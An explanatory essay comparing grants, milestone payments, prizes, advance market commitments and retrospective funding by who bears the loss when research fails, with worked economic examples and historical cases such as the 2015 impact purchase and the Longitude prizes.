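# Retrodictive Funding and Prizes: Moving the Risk of Failed Research from Funders to Researchers

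## Grants, prizes and retrospective funding: when the money is paid and who loses if the work fails

Retrospective funding is payment for completed research, or other completed work of public value, based on what the work achieved. Most research money is paid in advance. A government agency or a foundation reads a proposal, pays for the work and learns later whether it succeeded. Because research often fails, when the funder pays also determines who loses money.

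Under a grant, the funder of a $100,000 project pays at the start. If the project fails, the funder loses the $100,000, and the researcher loses time and perhaps some standing, but no money. If the funder instead promises $250,000 for a success, the researcher has to find the $100,000 elsewhere, such as from savings, a loan or an employer. If the project then fails, the researcher loses the $100,000 and the funder loses nothing. If it succeeds, the researcher comes out $150,000 ahead, and the funder pays two and a half times what the work cost. A funder who pays only for successes has to pay more for each one, because otherwise researchers would expect to lose money and would not take part.

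Economists call funding *push* when it pays for inputs before the work is done, and *pull* when it pays for outcomes afterwards. Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* describes push funding as paying for attempts and pull funding as promising to pay for success. In *The Case for Pull Funding at the National Institutes of Health*, Chethik (2026) compares the two to the options of a Wild West sheriff, who can pursue the best lead or post a bounty so that strangers who know more come forward.

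### Five ways of paying

Several arrangements fall between a pure grant and pure payment for results, and each one further from the grant leaves the funder with slightly less of the risk.

A *grant* leaves the whole financial risk with the funder. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, define grants as upfront payments for research whose output nobody can fully specify in a contract. They distinguish a grantmaker from a lender, who can ask for the money back, an equity investor, who owns a share of any success, and the client in a research contract, who says what the researcher must deliver. A grantmaker has none of these rights. In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation gave Ronald Rivest, a young professor at MIT, a grant titled "concrete computational complexity", which he and two colleagues used to develop RSA, the encryption method that opened the way to secure commerce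 on the internet. Some funders, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, choose researchers rather than projects. The institute supports them for seven years at a time and lets them set their own direction.

Under a contract with *milestone payments*, the funder pays in stages, after checking that the recipient has reached each agreed point. If a project fails halfway, the funder loses what it paid for the completed stages, and the recipient loses what it spent on the unfinished one. The US Department of Energy pays eight fusion companies this way. Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian (2026), who all worked on the programme as department officials, report in *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* that the department had committed $115.1 million and paid $36.5 million by September 2026. Each payment covers less than half the cost of its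 milestone, so a company needs outside funding even for the milestones it reaches.

An *inducement prize* is a reward that the funder promises in advance to whoever meets a stated goal. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. Teams that miss the goal get nothing, and in a race like this, the team that reaches it second also gets nothing. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) presents this as the great advantage for funders, who pay only for the final success. The funder's remaining risk is setting the wrong goal. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, show how a target drawn too broadly lets in entries that satisfy the wording but miss what the funder wanted. Some prizes avoid this problem by rewarding the best entry instead of setting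 a fixed standard. For example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a set desert course.

An *advance market commitment* is a binding promise to buy a product, or to subsidise its purchase, at a set price if someone develops it to a stated standard. If the money is paid as a top-up on each sale, the developer bears commercial as well as scientific risk, because a product that works but finds few buyers earns little. In the best-known example, donors committed $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccine for low-income countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, report that three vaccines have since been developed and more than 150 million children immunised.

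In *retrospective funding* proper, the funder sets no goal beforehand and pays for finished work according to its judged value. The researcher carries the risk that the work will fail, that the judges will not value the results, or that no funder will appear. In October 2021 Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, divided $1 million among 58 projects for work they had already done. *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (Buterin, 2021) describes how 22 voters allocated the money. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, had explained the reasoning earlier, in a line quoted in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*: "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful."

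Clancy and colleagues list fifteen methods of funding innovation, but not retrospective funding. Of the methods they list that pay for results, all except the prize for the best entry require the funder to define success in advance. They give artificial intelligence as a case where this is hard, because a policymaker may know that AI systems pose safety risks but be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. Retrospective funding is an attempt to pay for results in such cases. The funder still has to make the hard judgement about what counts as success, but makes it after the work instead of before.

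| Form | Who chooses the project | When money moves | Who bears the loss if the work fails | What the funder must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder, from proposals, or a researcher the funder has picked | Before or during the work | The funder | The promise of the proposal or the person |
| Milestone payments | Funder and recipient, by negotiation | After each verified stage | Both: the funder for stages already paid, the recipient for the rest | Whether the recipient has reached each stage |
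| Inducement prize | The funder sets the goal; entrants choose the approach | After someone meets the goal | The entrants, including those whom a rival beats | Whether an entry meets the written goal |
| Advance market commitment | The funder specifies the product; developers choose the approach | As buyers take the finished product | The developer | Whether the product meets the standard |
| Retrospective funding | The researcher | After the work, once its value is visible | The researcher, or an investor behind the researcher | How much good the work did |

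The columns tend to be correlated because people who stand to lose their own money also want to make the decisions. In the fusion programme, for example, private investors had put about $5.3 billion into the eight companies, nearly fifty times what the department had committed. Hsu and colleagues argue that the companies and their investors should therefore decide which risks to take, with the department giving advice. The department's contracting staff instead started with standard government contract terms, which the companies refused. Six months of talks ended in stalemate before the Secretary of Energy's office stepped in.

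Real programmes also combine funding types from different rows. Frontier is a group of corporate buyers that promises to purchase the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Its total commitment is $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Frontier describes itself as an advance market commitment, but it signs small deals with young companies, of roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million, and can pay for the tons before anyone has removed them, which is effectively push funding. Its larger contracts, of about $10 million to $50 million, commit it to buy tons if and when the supplier delivers them.

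### Three names, and the difference from an honour

"Retrodictive", "retroactive" and "retrospective" funding mean the same thing. Optimism and Buterin use "retroactive". Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding*, the documentation for a system that records public-interest work as digital certificates, uses "retrospective". "Retrodictive" comes from "retrodiction", a prediction run backwards to explain the past. The names differ partly because people invented the idea independently. Astral Codex Ten's *Lewis Carroll Invented Retroactive Public Goods Funding In 1894* counts at least five separate inventions of roughly the same idea under five different names, the earliest from 1988.

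A Nobel Prize also comes after the work, but it is a *recognition prize*, which rewards past achievement. Santos and Korzekwa (2022) quote a British government document that separates such prizes from inducement prizes. For the question of risk, it matters whether people plan around the money. A laboratory cannot meet its payroll out of a possible Nobel, whereas the Hypercerts documentation describes a contributor who starts work now because later payment is likely enough, in effect borrowing against it.

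By that test, some retrospective payments have been closer to honours. After Optimism's second round, its *RetroPGF2* reported that many recipients were grateful and surprised, and inferred that they had not been counting on the money. An unexpected payment rewards people who already took a risk. It cannot have persuaded them to take it, though it may persuade others next time.

### What one side knows and the other cannot check

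The argument over who should bear the loss if research fails rests on a few ideas from economics, most of them familiar from everyday life.

*Private information* is what one party to a deal knows and the other cannot see or check. Someone selling a used car knows whether the gearbox slips, and a researcher may know that a project is shakier, or far better, than the proposal suggests. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) gives the example of a scientist, hired by a drug company, who sees test results or microscope readings that no one else can interpret. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) note in *Designing Scientific Grants* that applicants can lack information too, since they are often unsure what the grantmaker hopes to read.

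*Adverse selection* happens when an offer mostly attracts the people the other side least wants. If buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they will offer a middling price, so owners of good cars keep them and mostly bad cars are left for sale. A grant that covers everyone's costs appeals to researchers with hopeless projects as much as to those with brilliant ones, and if both can write a confident proposal, the funder may struggle to tell them apart.

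*Screening* is the remedy: terms that only people with good prospects will accept, so that they sort themselves. A sales job that pays nothing but commission puts off applicants who doubt they can sell. The logic for research fits on one line. Write *c* for the cost of the work, *p* for its chance of success and *P* for the size of a prize. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will accept a grant that covers *c* whatever *p* may be, but will try for the prize only if

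*p* × *P* ≥ *c*.

With a cost of $100,000 and a prize of $250,000, anyone whose chance of success is below 40% won't enter, and the funder never needs to learn those chances. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026, preliminary draft) builds a model on this difference, in which push funding screens firms on their costs alone, while pull funding screens them on their costs and chances together. But the funder pays the same prize to everyone who succeeds, so a researcher who was certain of success collects $250,000 for $100,000 of work, and the funder cannot tell that a smaller prize would have been enough.

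*Moral hazard* concerns how one side behaves after a deal is made, when the other cannot watch. A decorator paid by the hour has little reason to hurry once the customer has left for work, unlike one paid a fixed price for the finished room. With grants, the extreme case is a recipient who takes the money and does none of the research, but the more common case is probably a researcher who drifts on to more congenial work. *Push or pull?* (2015), a working paper from Lancaster University, argues that the strength of prizes is that rewarding output gives researchers good reason to put in effort that no funder could observe.

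Economists also distinguish between judging something *ex ante*, on what people knew before it began, and *ex post*, on how it turned out. Home insurance is a sensible purchase ex ante, even in a year when the house does not burn down. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) uses the terms for scientific review of proposals (ex ante) and of completed work (ex post). A project with a 40% chance of a great discovery can be an excellent bet ex ante and a total loss ex post. If it fails, a researcher paid strictly for results gets the same as one whose foolish project failed.

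That possibility is why most people want extra money before they will accept an uncertain reward. Suppose a freelance designer can choose between $1,000 for a job and a coin toss for $2,000 or nothing. Both are worth $1,000 on average, but most designers with rent to pay would take the certain $1,000. A designer who will accept the coin toss only if a win pays $2,600 requires an average of $1,300, and the extra $300 is that designer's *risk premium*. Similarly, if the $100,000 project has even odds of success, a $200,000 prize breaks even on average. A researcher who holds out for $260,000, which is worth $130,000 on average, is asking for a premium of $30,000.

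When research is unlikely to succeed, the payment for success has to be large even without a premium. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?* works through the case of a vaccine to cut methane from livestock, with a 3% chance of success and an expected cost of $1.8 million per attempt. A developer would need the prospect of $60 million to break even on average. The funder no longer loses money on failed attempts, but it gives up at least part of that saving by paying more for success.

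### Who should carry the loss

People who accept these definitions still disagree about which kind of funding to use. Those who favor paying for results say that if researchers know their own chances best, they should bear the risk of failure. Chethik argues that doctors and companies have clues about new uses for old drugs that a public agency cannot easily get. Delaney makes a similar point about AI safety research in *AI safety prizes*, saying that applicants may know things about their prospects that they cannot convincingly show.

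Defenders of paying in advance reply that many able researchers do not have $100,000 to risk. Azoulay and Li point out that prizes require innovators to put up capital and bear the risk, which limits who can take part and what they dare to try. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that physical experiments need cash upfront, and concludes that retroactive payment can supplement public grants but may never fully replace them.

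Other proposals would shift the risk from both researchers and funders to investors. Investors could pay for a project now in return for an impact certificate, a tradable claim on whatever a retrospective funder later pays for it. Researchers would draw a salary, and investors who can afford to lose money would bear the loss if the project failed.

Some critics would keep after-the-fact rewards out of dangerous fields. An investor who funds a dangerous project loses only the stake if it goes wrong, however much it harms others, but collects the full reward if it happens to succeed. They argue that this encourages investors to take too many risks in research that could badly harm people who never agreed to those risks.

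## The case for paying after results: researchers know their own chances better

People who favour paying for results usually combine three independent claims. The first is that researchers know things about their own projects that a funder cannot see. The second is that payment for success makes people work at succeeding, whereas grants make them work at writing proposals. The third is that a funder can judge finished work more cheaply and accurately than it can forecast the results of a proposal. The first two are reasons for the researcher in particular to bear the loss when a project fails. The third is only a reason for the funder to wait before paying, since an investor could bear the loss in the meantime.

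### Two researchers whom the funder cannot tell apart

Suppose researchers A and B each need $100,000 for a project, and a success by either would be worth $300,000 to a funder. A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 10% chance. Each researcher knows their own chance, but the funder knows only that the average is 30%. Asking them doesn't help, because B loses nothing by claiming a 50% chance too.

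If the funder knew each project's chances, it would give A a grant and reject B. Each project costs $100,000. A's returns $150,000 on average, a gain of $50,000, while B's returns $30,000, a loss of $70,000. But the funder can't tell which is which. It would lose $20,000 on average by funding both and $10,000 by picking one at random, so a careful grantmaker funds neither, and A's good project goes unfunded.

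Suppose the funder instead offers a prize for success. A expects to win half the time and breaks even at a prize of $200,000. B expects to win one time in ten and breaks even at $1,000,000. Any prize between those two figures attracts only A. The funder gains from a success only if the prize is below $300,000, so both sides expect to gain from a prize between $200,000 and $300,000. At $250,000, A expects to receive $125,000 for $100,000 of work, and the funder has an even chance of getting something worth $300,000 for $250,000, so each gains $25,000 on average.

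| Arrangement | Who does the work | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Funder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to both | A and B | $0 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| Grants to neither | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Prize of $250,000 | A | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Grant to A, if the funder could see the chances | A | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |

The prize recovers the whole $50,000 that A's project is worth, but $25,000 of it goes to A. The funder has to give up this share, which economists call an *information rent*, because it knows less than A does about the project's chances.

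The screening condition *p* × *P* ≥ *c* means that researchers enter only if *p* ≥ *c*/*P*, so the funder sets the cut-off when it chooses the prize. If the prize equals *V*, the full value of a success, every project worth its cost goes ahead and no others do, but the researchers keep the entire gain. A smaller prize saves the funder money but loses some good projects. With a prize of $250,000, a researcher with a 35% chance of success stays out, even though the project would return $105,000 on average and cost $100,000.

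In *Procuring Knowledge*, Maurer and Scotchmer (2003) cite a drug industry estimate that fewer than one in five development efforts succeed, so a reward paid only for success has to be at least five times the average cost of an attempt. They also call prizes a crude way of choosing among ideas. The sponsor usually can't see what the work costs, so a prize that is too small for one good project may be far too large for another and attract too many competitors.

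The example assumes that researchers judge their chances correctly and demand no risk premium. But the funder is protected even if they misjudge their chances. Suppose B overestimates the chance of success at 50% and enters for the $250,000 prize. B loses $75,000 on average, while the funder still gains $5,000, because it pays only when it receives something worth more than the prize. Overall, the project costs $70,000 more than it returns, and B bears the whole loss. That loss should matter to a funder that cares about researchers or how a field spends its time, though a funder that cares only about its own budget can ignore it.

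### Patents, prizes and research contracts

The economist Brian Wright first formalized this reasoning in *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983). He compared prizes with patents, which give the inventor a temporary monopoly, and with research contracts, which pay for inputs and so resemble grants. According to *Prizes vs Patents*, a review of the economic literature, the choice among them depends on what the sponsor knows and what the inventors know better.

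A patent requires the least knowledge from the sponsor, because inventors choose their own projects and the market reveals what the results are worth. But the monopoly price shuts out customers who would have paid the cost of making the product. A prize avoids the monopoly, but the sponsor has to know roughly what the invention is worth to set the amount. With a contract, the sponsor has to know what the work should cost. Under Wright's assumptions, none of the three achieves the best possible outcome, and patents look relatively better the less the sponsor knows about value and cost.

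Researchers' private information favours prizes only when it concerns the cost or the chance of success and the sponsor has a good idea of what success is worth. Suppose two researchers each have a 50% chance of success, but one needs $100,000 and the other $200,000. They break even at prizes of $200,000 and $400,000, so a prize of $250,000 attracts only the one with the lower cost. Now suppose both need $100,000, but one result would be worth $300,000 and the other $50,000, and only the researchers know which. If both results would satisfy the rules, a prize of $250,000 attracts both researchers, and the sponsor may pay $250,000 for a result worth $50,000. A patent handles this case better, because an invention that nobody wants earns nothing. If the sponsor knows everything the researchers know, it has no reason to pay an information rent and might as well use a contract or a grant.

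Retrospective funding is meant to provide the advantage of patents without the monopoly. The funder sets the payment after the value of the results becomes visible, so researchers have a reason to go ahead if they privately know that their results will be valuable, but not if they know that their results will merely satisfy a rule.

Wright's model supports the case for A and B less directly than it may seem. Maurer and Scotchmer place it among models in which everyone knows how research spending turns into knowledge, so nobody has an idea that others lack. They prefer to start from *scarce ideas*, which occur to one person and meet a need that no sponsor has yet described. A sponsor can announce a prize in advance for a known need, such as a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. It can hardly write the performance standard for a scarce idea beforehand, so it has to set the terms of the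 reward afterwards.

Google came close to this in 2002, when it offered a prize for a program that would do something interesting with a collection of web pages. The winner combined the pages with census address data so that people could limit a search to a geographic area. Any competent programmer could have built this once someone had suggested it, but Google wanted the suggestion itself. In such cases, the researcher's private information includes the idea for the project. I think this is the best reason to pay afterwards rather than offer a prize with a fixed goal.

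The weakness is that the funder already has the result when it decides what to pay. *Prizes vs Patents* notes that Wright also saw that an authority awarding prizes may be tempted to offer too little once the invention exists. Maurer and Scotchmer suggest that a court could enforce the promise if it can verify something about the invention's merits, or that a sponsor could earn trust by repeatedly paying fairly. It also helps if the inventor can refuse a low offer. In 1839 the French state bought the rights to Daguerre's photographic process for pensions totalling 10,000 francs a year, and it had to offer at least what the inventors thought their patent was worth. Someone who publishes a mathematical proof doesn't have this bargaining power, because they have no patent to keep if the offer is too low.

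### Acting on beliefs that reviewers do not share

Gross and Bergstrom reach a similar conclusion from a model with no money in it. Their scientists want to change what their colleagues believe, because that is what journals reward. To value an experiment, a scientist takes each possible result, multiplies its probability by the amount it would shift beliefs, and adds up the products. What matters is whose probabilities go into the sum:

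value when judged on results = sum of (*investigator's* probability of each result × shift in peers' beliefs)

value when judged on a proposal = sum of (*reviewers'* probability of each result × shift in peers' beliefs)

In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, an investigator gives a surprising claim a 90% chance of being true, reviewers give it 10%, and an experiment would settle the matter. The error in a belief is the square of its distance from the truth. Learning that the claim is true would reduce the reviewers' error by 0.9² = 0.81, while learning that it is false would reduce it by only 0.1² = 0.01. The investigator expects an average reduction of 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73. The reviewers, using their own probabilities, expect 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If both gave a different claim a 50% chance, both would expect a reduction of 0.25. A grant panel would therefore prefer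 the 50% claim, while an investigator who expects to be judged on results would pursue the surprising one.

The instructions given to reviewers also matter. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a definitive test for life on Mars in a field where 70% of scientists are sure there is none and 30% are equally sure there is some. They count a changed mind as 1 and a confirmed belief as 0. An investigator who is sure that Mars is lifeless expects the test to convert the other 30%, and so values it at 0.3. One who is sure there is life values it at 0.7. If reviewers care only about what they will learn themselves, they value the test at zero, since each expects to be proved right. If they care about what the whole field will learn, their average valuation is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A grantmaker could therefore recover some of the lost value by telling reviewers to consider what the field will learn,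 and by having them meet to discover where they disagree.

Judging research on its results doesn't reward every eccentric belief. Most experiments are not definitive, and a field that is almost certain of something will dismiss a contrary result as a fluke. In the model, investigators therefore do best with questions on which their colleagues are largely, but not wholly, convinced of the wrong answer. When simulated investigators chose among randomly drawn questions, those who wanted to publish mostly picked claims that the field somewhat doubted, while those who wanted grants picked questions on which opinion was evenly split.

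Gross and Bergstrom connect their result with a survey of scientists who received money from Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme for COVID-19 research. Asked what they would do with steadier, unconstrained funding at their current level, 78% said they would change their research direction "a lot", and 44% said they would pursue hypotheses that others think unlikely. This is decent evidence that proposal reviewers hold scientists back. It is weaker evidence for paying after results, because funders can also provide unconstrained money in advance.

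The model also doesn't show whether the investigator is right. It describes which questions people will choose, not which choices are good for science, and it compares questions of roughly equal importance. Judging studies by their results is also known to encourage scientists to report selectively and to search their data for something publishable. For this reason, some journals now accept studies based on their design, before the results exist. A funder that pays for striking findings would create the same temptation and add a financial incentive.

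### Effort on research instead of proposals

Suppose A's 50% chance depends on months of tedious checking that no funder could observe. Without the checking, the chance is 40%, and A would need $15,000 to make it worthwhile. Under a grant, A receives the same amount either way. Under a $250,000 prize, the checking raises A's expected winnings by $25,000, so A does it. *Push or pull?* attributes this advantage to rewarding output.

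Maurer and Scotchmer explain why it is hard for a funder to pay the true cost of careful work. Accounts show what a laboratory spent, but not how much of that spending the result required, and a sponsor that reimburses everything may pay for beach trips disguised as research conferences. Laboratories also spread equipment and staff time over many projects, so even the researcher may not know what one of them cost.

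An applicant who improves a grant proposal is more likely to get the money, whether or not the research gets any better. Christiano and Grace (2015) argue in *Projections vs. Evaluations* that paying afterwards rewards performance instead of fundraising and reduces the need to check whether recipients are complying with the terms of a grant. Researchers paid this way can still oversell what they have done, but the funder can compare their claims with the work.

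### Judging finished work: the 2015 Impact Purchase

Most people buy a finished shirt in a shop rather than pay a tailor in advance. Ben Kuhn's *Explaining impact purchases* uses this comparison to argue for paying after results. A tailor who is paid only for finished shirts bears the loss if the cloth runs out, and so has good reason to finish. More important, in Kuhn's view, customers can see the shirt before they buy it. This matters far more in philanthropy, where it is much harder to predict how good something will be.

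Vitalik Buterin also argues for retrospective funding mainly on the grounds that finished work is easier to judge. A standing body that pays for useful work could leave forecasting to others, who would start projects in the hope of payment.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, and Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, tried the idea with their own money six years before Optimism's first round. Christiano had earlier proposed impact certificates, which he called *certificates of impact*, reasoning that a philanthropist should be willing to pay as much for the certificate as for causing the good deed behind it. He thought this would suit research in particular, because funders are often badly equipped to predict what researchers will produce. Projections vs. Evaluations adds that evaluating past work produces information that others can use. It concedes that someone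 still has to find the starting capital, and suggests that small projects could grow gradually out of their own successes.

In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* (2015), Christiano and Grace announced that they would spend $10,000 on completed projects, in ten monthly rounds of $1,000. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. Sellers named the lowest sum they would accept to undo the good their project had done, and could sell up to half of that good. According to *The (reverse) auction*, the buyers set prices by starting with a high offer per unit of impact and lowering it until the purchases fitted the budget. A seller's asking price affected whether a sale took place but not what the buyers paid, so sellers had no reason to exaggerate.

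One reader asked whether the buyers would pay for a donated lottery ticket that was a good bet but lost. They would not, because the ticket did no good. Researcher A would likewise go unpaid after an unlucky failure.

The first round drew eight submissions. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) reports that the buyers set three aside as too hard to evaluate, including one for mentoring, and bought shares in two others. They paid $600 for half of a blog post by Kuhn on whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties for readers of a Harry Potter fan novel. They valued the whole blog post at $600 of extra donations. They estimated that groups close to effective altruism moved about $500,000 a year through donation matching, and that a full understanding of matching might improve this by $6,000 a year. They credited the post with perhaps a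 thirtieth of that understanding and an effect lasting three years. Because the buyers used such figures only to rank projects against one another, the price they paid for half the post did not have to match their estimate of its value.

In the second round, the buyers chose from twelve submissions and paid $1,000 for one seventieth of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne. *Impact Purchase: Round 2* says the hard part was separating the group's effect from that of the informal community around it. After several conversations, the buyers had only a vague feeling about the answer, and gave the group 10% of the credit. They mostly declined to buy projects whose benefits had not yet appeared, such as a good influence on people who had not yet done anything differently. In the third round, outside buyers joined, and one paid a price that valued the Melbourne project at $50,000,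 while Christiano and Grace were buying at a valuation of $119,000.

The buyers had trouble dividing credit throughout. Under the revised rules in *Impact purchase: changes and round 2*, they might pay $10 for a cake but only $2 to the person who provided the ingredients and $3 to the person who baked it, because they could not tell how much each had contributed. Members of a large research team would likewise receive less in total than their work was worth unless they agreed to sell it together.

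The experiment gives only modest support to the claim that judging finished work is accurate and takes little effort. Christiano and Grace found it hard to evaluate projects quickly enough to justify the effort for such small sums, and even in hindsight their valuations depended on guesses about credit and lasting effects. They expected evaluation to become easier with practice and with more similar projects to compare, much as shoppers can choose a bottle of ketchup without calculating its value from first principles. That seems plausible for blog posts, but less so for research that has no similar earlier work to compare it with.

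The rounds could not test whether payment for results attracts researchers with good prospects, because the buyers accepted work from 2014, before anyone knew about the money. The buyers said they expected to pay largely for things that would have happened anyway. By the time of *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015), they had spent half of the $10,000 and were receiving few new applications. For the last $5,000, they replaced the auction with haggling and asked sellers for only one sentence and a price.

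Kuhn saw that Christiano and Grace were really buying an incentive for people to do more such work. That incentive would last only as long as people expected someone to keep buying, and Kuhn warned that it would vanish if the programme stopped and nobody took it over. *The Case for Impact Purchase* later reported that the project's website was inactive.

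## The case for paying in advance: researchers cannot easily carry the loss

The $250,000 prize attracted researcher A because A was assumed to have $100,000 to spend on the project and to care only about the average outcome. Few researchers fit that description. A laboratory has to pay salaries and buy equipment long before it has a result to sell. Most researchers also have much less money than the bodies that fund them, and they stake years on one or two projects while a funder supports hundreds. Defenders of grants argue that whoever can bear a loss most easily should bear it, and that this is nearly always the funder. If they are right, a prize can make good use of researchers' private information and still cost more than it saves.

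### What a cautious researcher needs

Suppose A has $150,000 in savings. Economists describe caution with a *utility function*, which converts a person's wealth into how much they value it. A common choice is the logarithm, under which equal proportional changes in wealth matter equally, so losing half of one's money is as bad as doubling it is good.

If the project fails, A is left with $50,000, a third of the original savings. At even odds, A will therefore take the risk only if success would at least triple the savings, to $450,000. In symbols, A enters if

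½ ln(50,000) + ½ ln(50,000 + *P*) ≥ ln(150,000),

which simplifies to 50,000 × (50,000 + *P*) ≥ 150,000², or *P* ≥ $400,000.

A prize of $200,000 was enough when A cared only about averages, but the cautious A needs $400,000. A's risk premium is $100,000 on average, as much as the research itself costs. Success is worth only $300,000 to the funder, so no sensible funder will offer the larger prize, and a project that would return $150,000 on average for $100,000 of work doesn't happen.

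The same calculation for other levels of savings shows how strongly the answer depends on wealth:

| A's savings | What A has left after a failure | Smallest prize A will accept |
|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | $10,000 | $1,200,000 |
| $150,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $300,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $900,000 | about $211,000 |

The $250,000 prize attracts A only if A has at least $300,000. It also favors wealth over the chance of success. A millionaire with a 45% chance of success would enter for $250,000, while A, with a 50% chance but only $150,000 in wealth, would stay out.

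"Savings" here should count everything A can draw on, including future pay. A tenured professor therefore has more savings than the money in their bank account, unlike a junior researcher whose contract ends next year.

### Why A cannot simply borrow

With no savings and no credit, A can't start, whether the prize is $250,000 or $10 million. A bank may not lend A the money, because it knows no more about A and B than the funder does. Suppose the funder offers $300,000, the most it can afford, and a bank lends $100,000 against the prize. If the bank knew it was lending to A, it could break even by asking for $200,000 after a success. But B would apply too, because a borrower with no savings loses nothing by defaulting. If half the borrowers are like B, only 30% succeed, and the bank needs about $333,000 from each success. That is more than the prize, so the bank doesn't lend. Researchers'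 private information is the main reason to offer a prize, but it also stops them from raising the money to compete for one. An investor who understood the field better than a bank might be able to tell A from B.

Insurance has a similar problem. Carnehl and colleagues point out that an insurer would need specialist knowledge both to judge a project's prospects beforehand and to judge afterwards what the researcher did. A policy that paid out after every failure would attract B and give A less reason to do the tedious checking that raises the chance of success.

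There is some evidence that a shortage of money stops research. Azoulay and Li cite two studies. In one, among small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for early-stage grants, getting a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. The other examined grants that George Soros funded for more than 28,000 Soviet scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed and public support for science almost disappeared. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff for getting one, and led some to stay in science. These scientists already had the training and presumably the ideas, so what they lacked seems to have been money.

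If a funder pays for 100 independent projects like A's, it spends $10 million and expects about 50 successes, worth $15 million in total. It loses money only if fewer than 34 succeed, and the chance of that is below one in a thousand. A has only one project, and a 50% chance of losing everything put into it. The funder therefore needs almost no risk premium to bear a loss that A would demand $100,000 to bear.

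Azoulay and Li use a more extreme case, in which 200,000 independent projects each cost $1 million and have a tiny chance of curing cancer. They put the chance that at least one succeeds at 87%. (That figure requires each project to have a one in 100,000 chance. Their text gives a chance a hundred times smaller, which would make the chance of at least one success about 2%.) Hardly anyone would stake $1 million on one such project, but a society might gladly pay for all of them.

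The argument depends on the projects failing independently, which isn't guaranteed. Grants that share an assumption can fail together if it is wrong, so funding a hundred of them spreads the risk much less than funding a hundred unrelated projects. For many years the US National Institutes of Health concentrated its Alzheimer's funding on the hypothesis that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid cause the disease, and drugs based on it failed repeatedly.

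### Paying part in advance

The funder can bear part of the loss. Suppose it pays A $50,000 at the start and promises another $125,000 for success. A then ends up with $100,000 after a failure or $225,000 after a success. Since 100,000 × 225,000 = 150,000², A is just willing to go ahead. The funder expects to pay $50,000 plus half of $125,000, or $112,500, for something worth $150,000 on average.

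B still stays out. B would have to put in $50,000 for a 10% chance of $125,000, and so would lose $37,500 on average. The screening works because B has to risk some money, although much less than under a pure prize. Other divisions also work on paper:

| Paid in advance | Smallest prize A accepts | Funder's expected cost with A | B's average loss from entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
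| $50,000 | $125,000 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| $75,000 | $55,000 | $102,500 | $19,500 |
| $90,000 | about $20,700 | about $100,400 | about $7,900 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |

A larger advance makes A cheaper to hire but also makes it harder to deter B. If only the cost of A mattered, the funder should pay nearly everything in advance. At $90,000, however, B loses only about $7,900 on average, and a researcher who enjoys the work or needs the position might accept that. The calculation also assumes that the funder can ensure the advance is spent on research. If B could keep the $50,000 and do nothing, the scheme would attract B.

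The mixed scheme also doesn't help a researcher with no savings, who can't supply the other $50,000. That researcher needs the full $100,000 in advance, but B would accept that offer as readily as A. The funder then has to choose between them by reading their proposals, as grantmakers already do.

Britain's famous longitude prize ended up combining a reward for success with funding in advance. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude at sea. *Why innovation prizes fail* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that the commissioners rejected more than a hundred weak proposals over 23 years before they held a formal meeting, where they gave the clockmaker John Harrison money for further development. Royal Museums Greenwich (2010) describes the payments that followed, typically about £500 every three or four years, as "in effect research grants". They kept Harrison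 working for decades, until the commissioners paid him a much larger reward of £7,500 in 1765. The 1714 Act had already named the "want of money for trials and experiments" as an obstacle. The promised reward probably mattered too, since a separate Royal Museums Greenwich article says Harrison first travelled the 180 miles to London with it in view.

Organisers of modern prizes have adopted the same arrangement. A new Longitude Prize, launched in 2014, offered £8 million for a quick test for bacterial infections. Its organisers later added a separate fund of up to £2 million to help as many registered teams as possible submit an entry, according to Longitude Prize's *New funding announcement and third round of submissions now under review*. Dementia Researcher's *Bag a hefty research prize to turbocharge innovation* reports that the team of one entrant, the microbiologist Emma Hayhurst, received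 £16,000, enough to employ a research assistant for six months.

A second Longitude Prize, for technology that helps people with dementia live independently, went further. It gave 24 teams £80,000 each and five finalists £300,000 each, and reserved £1 million for the winner. More than three quarters of the £4.4 million was due before anyone had won. But judges picked the 24 teams from 163 eligible applications, according to Innovate UK's *Process evaluation of the Longitude Prize on Dementia Discovery Awards* (2024). The organisers were therefore again forecasting success from proposals, whereas A and B in the example select themselves. It is also unclear how many newcomers the early money brought in. Of 35 applicants who answered a survey, 32 had received funding to develop technology before.

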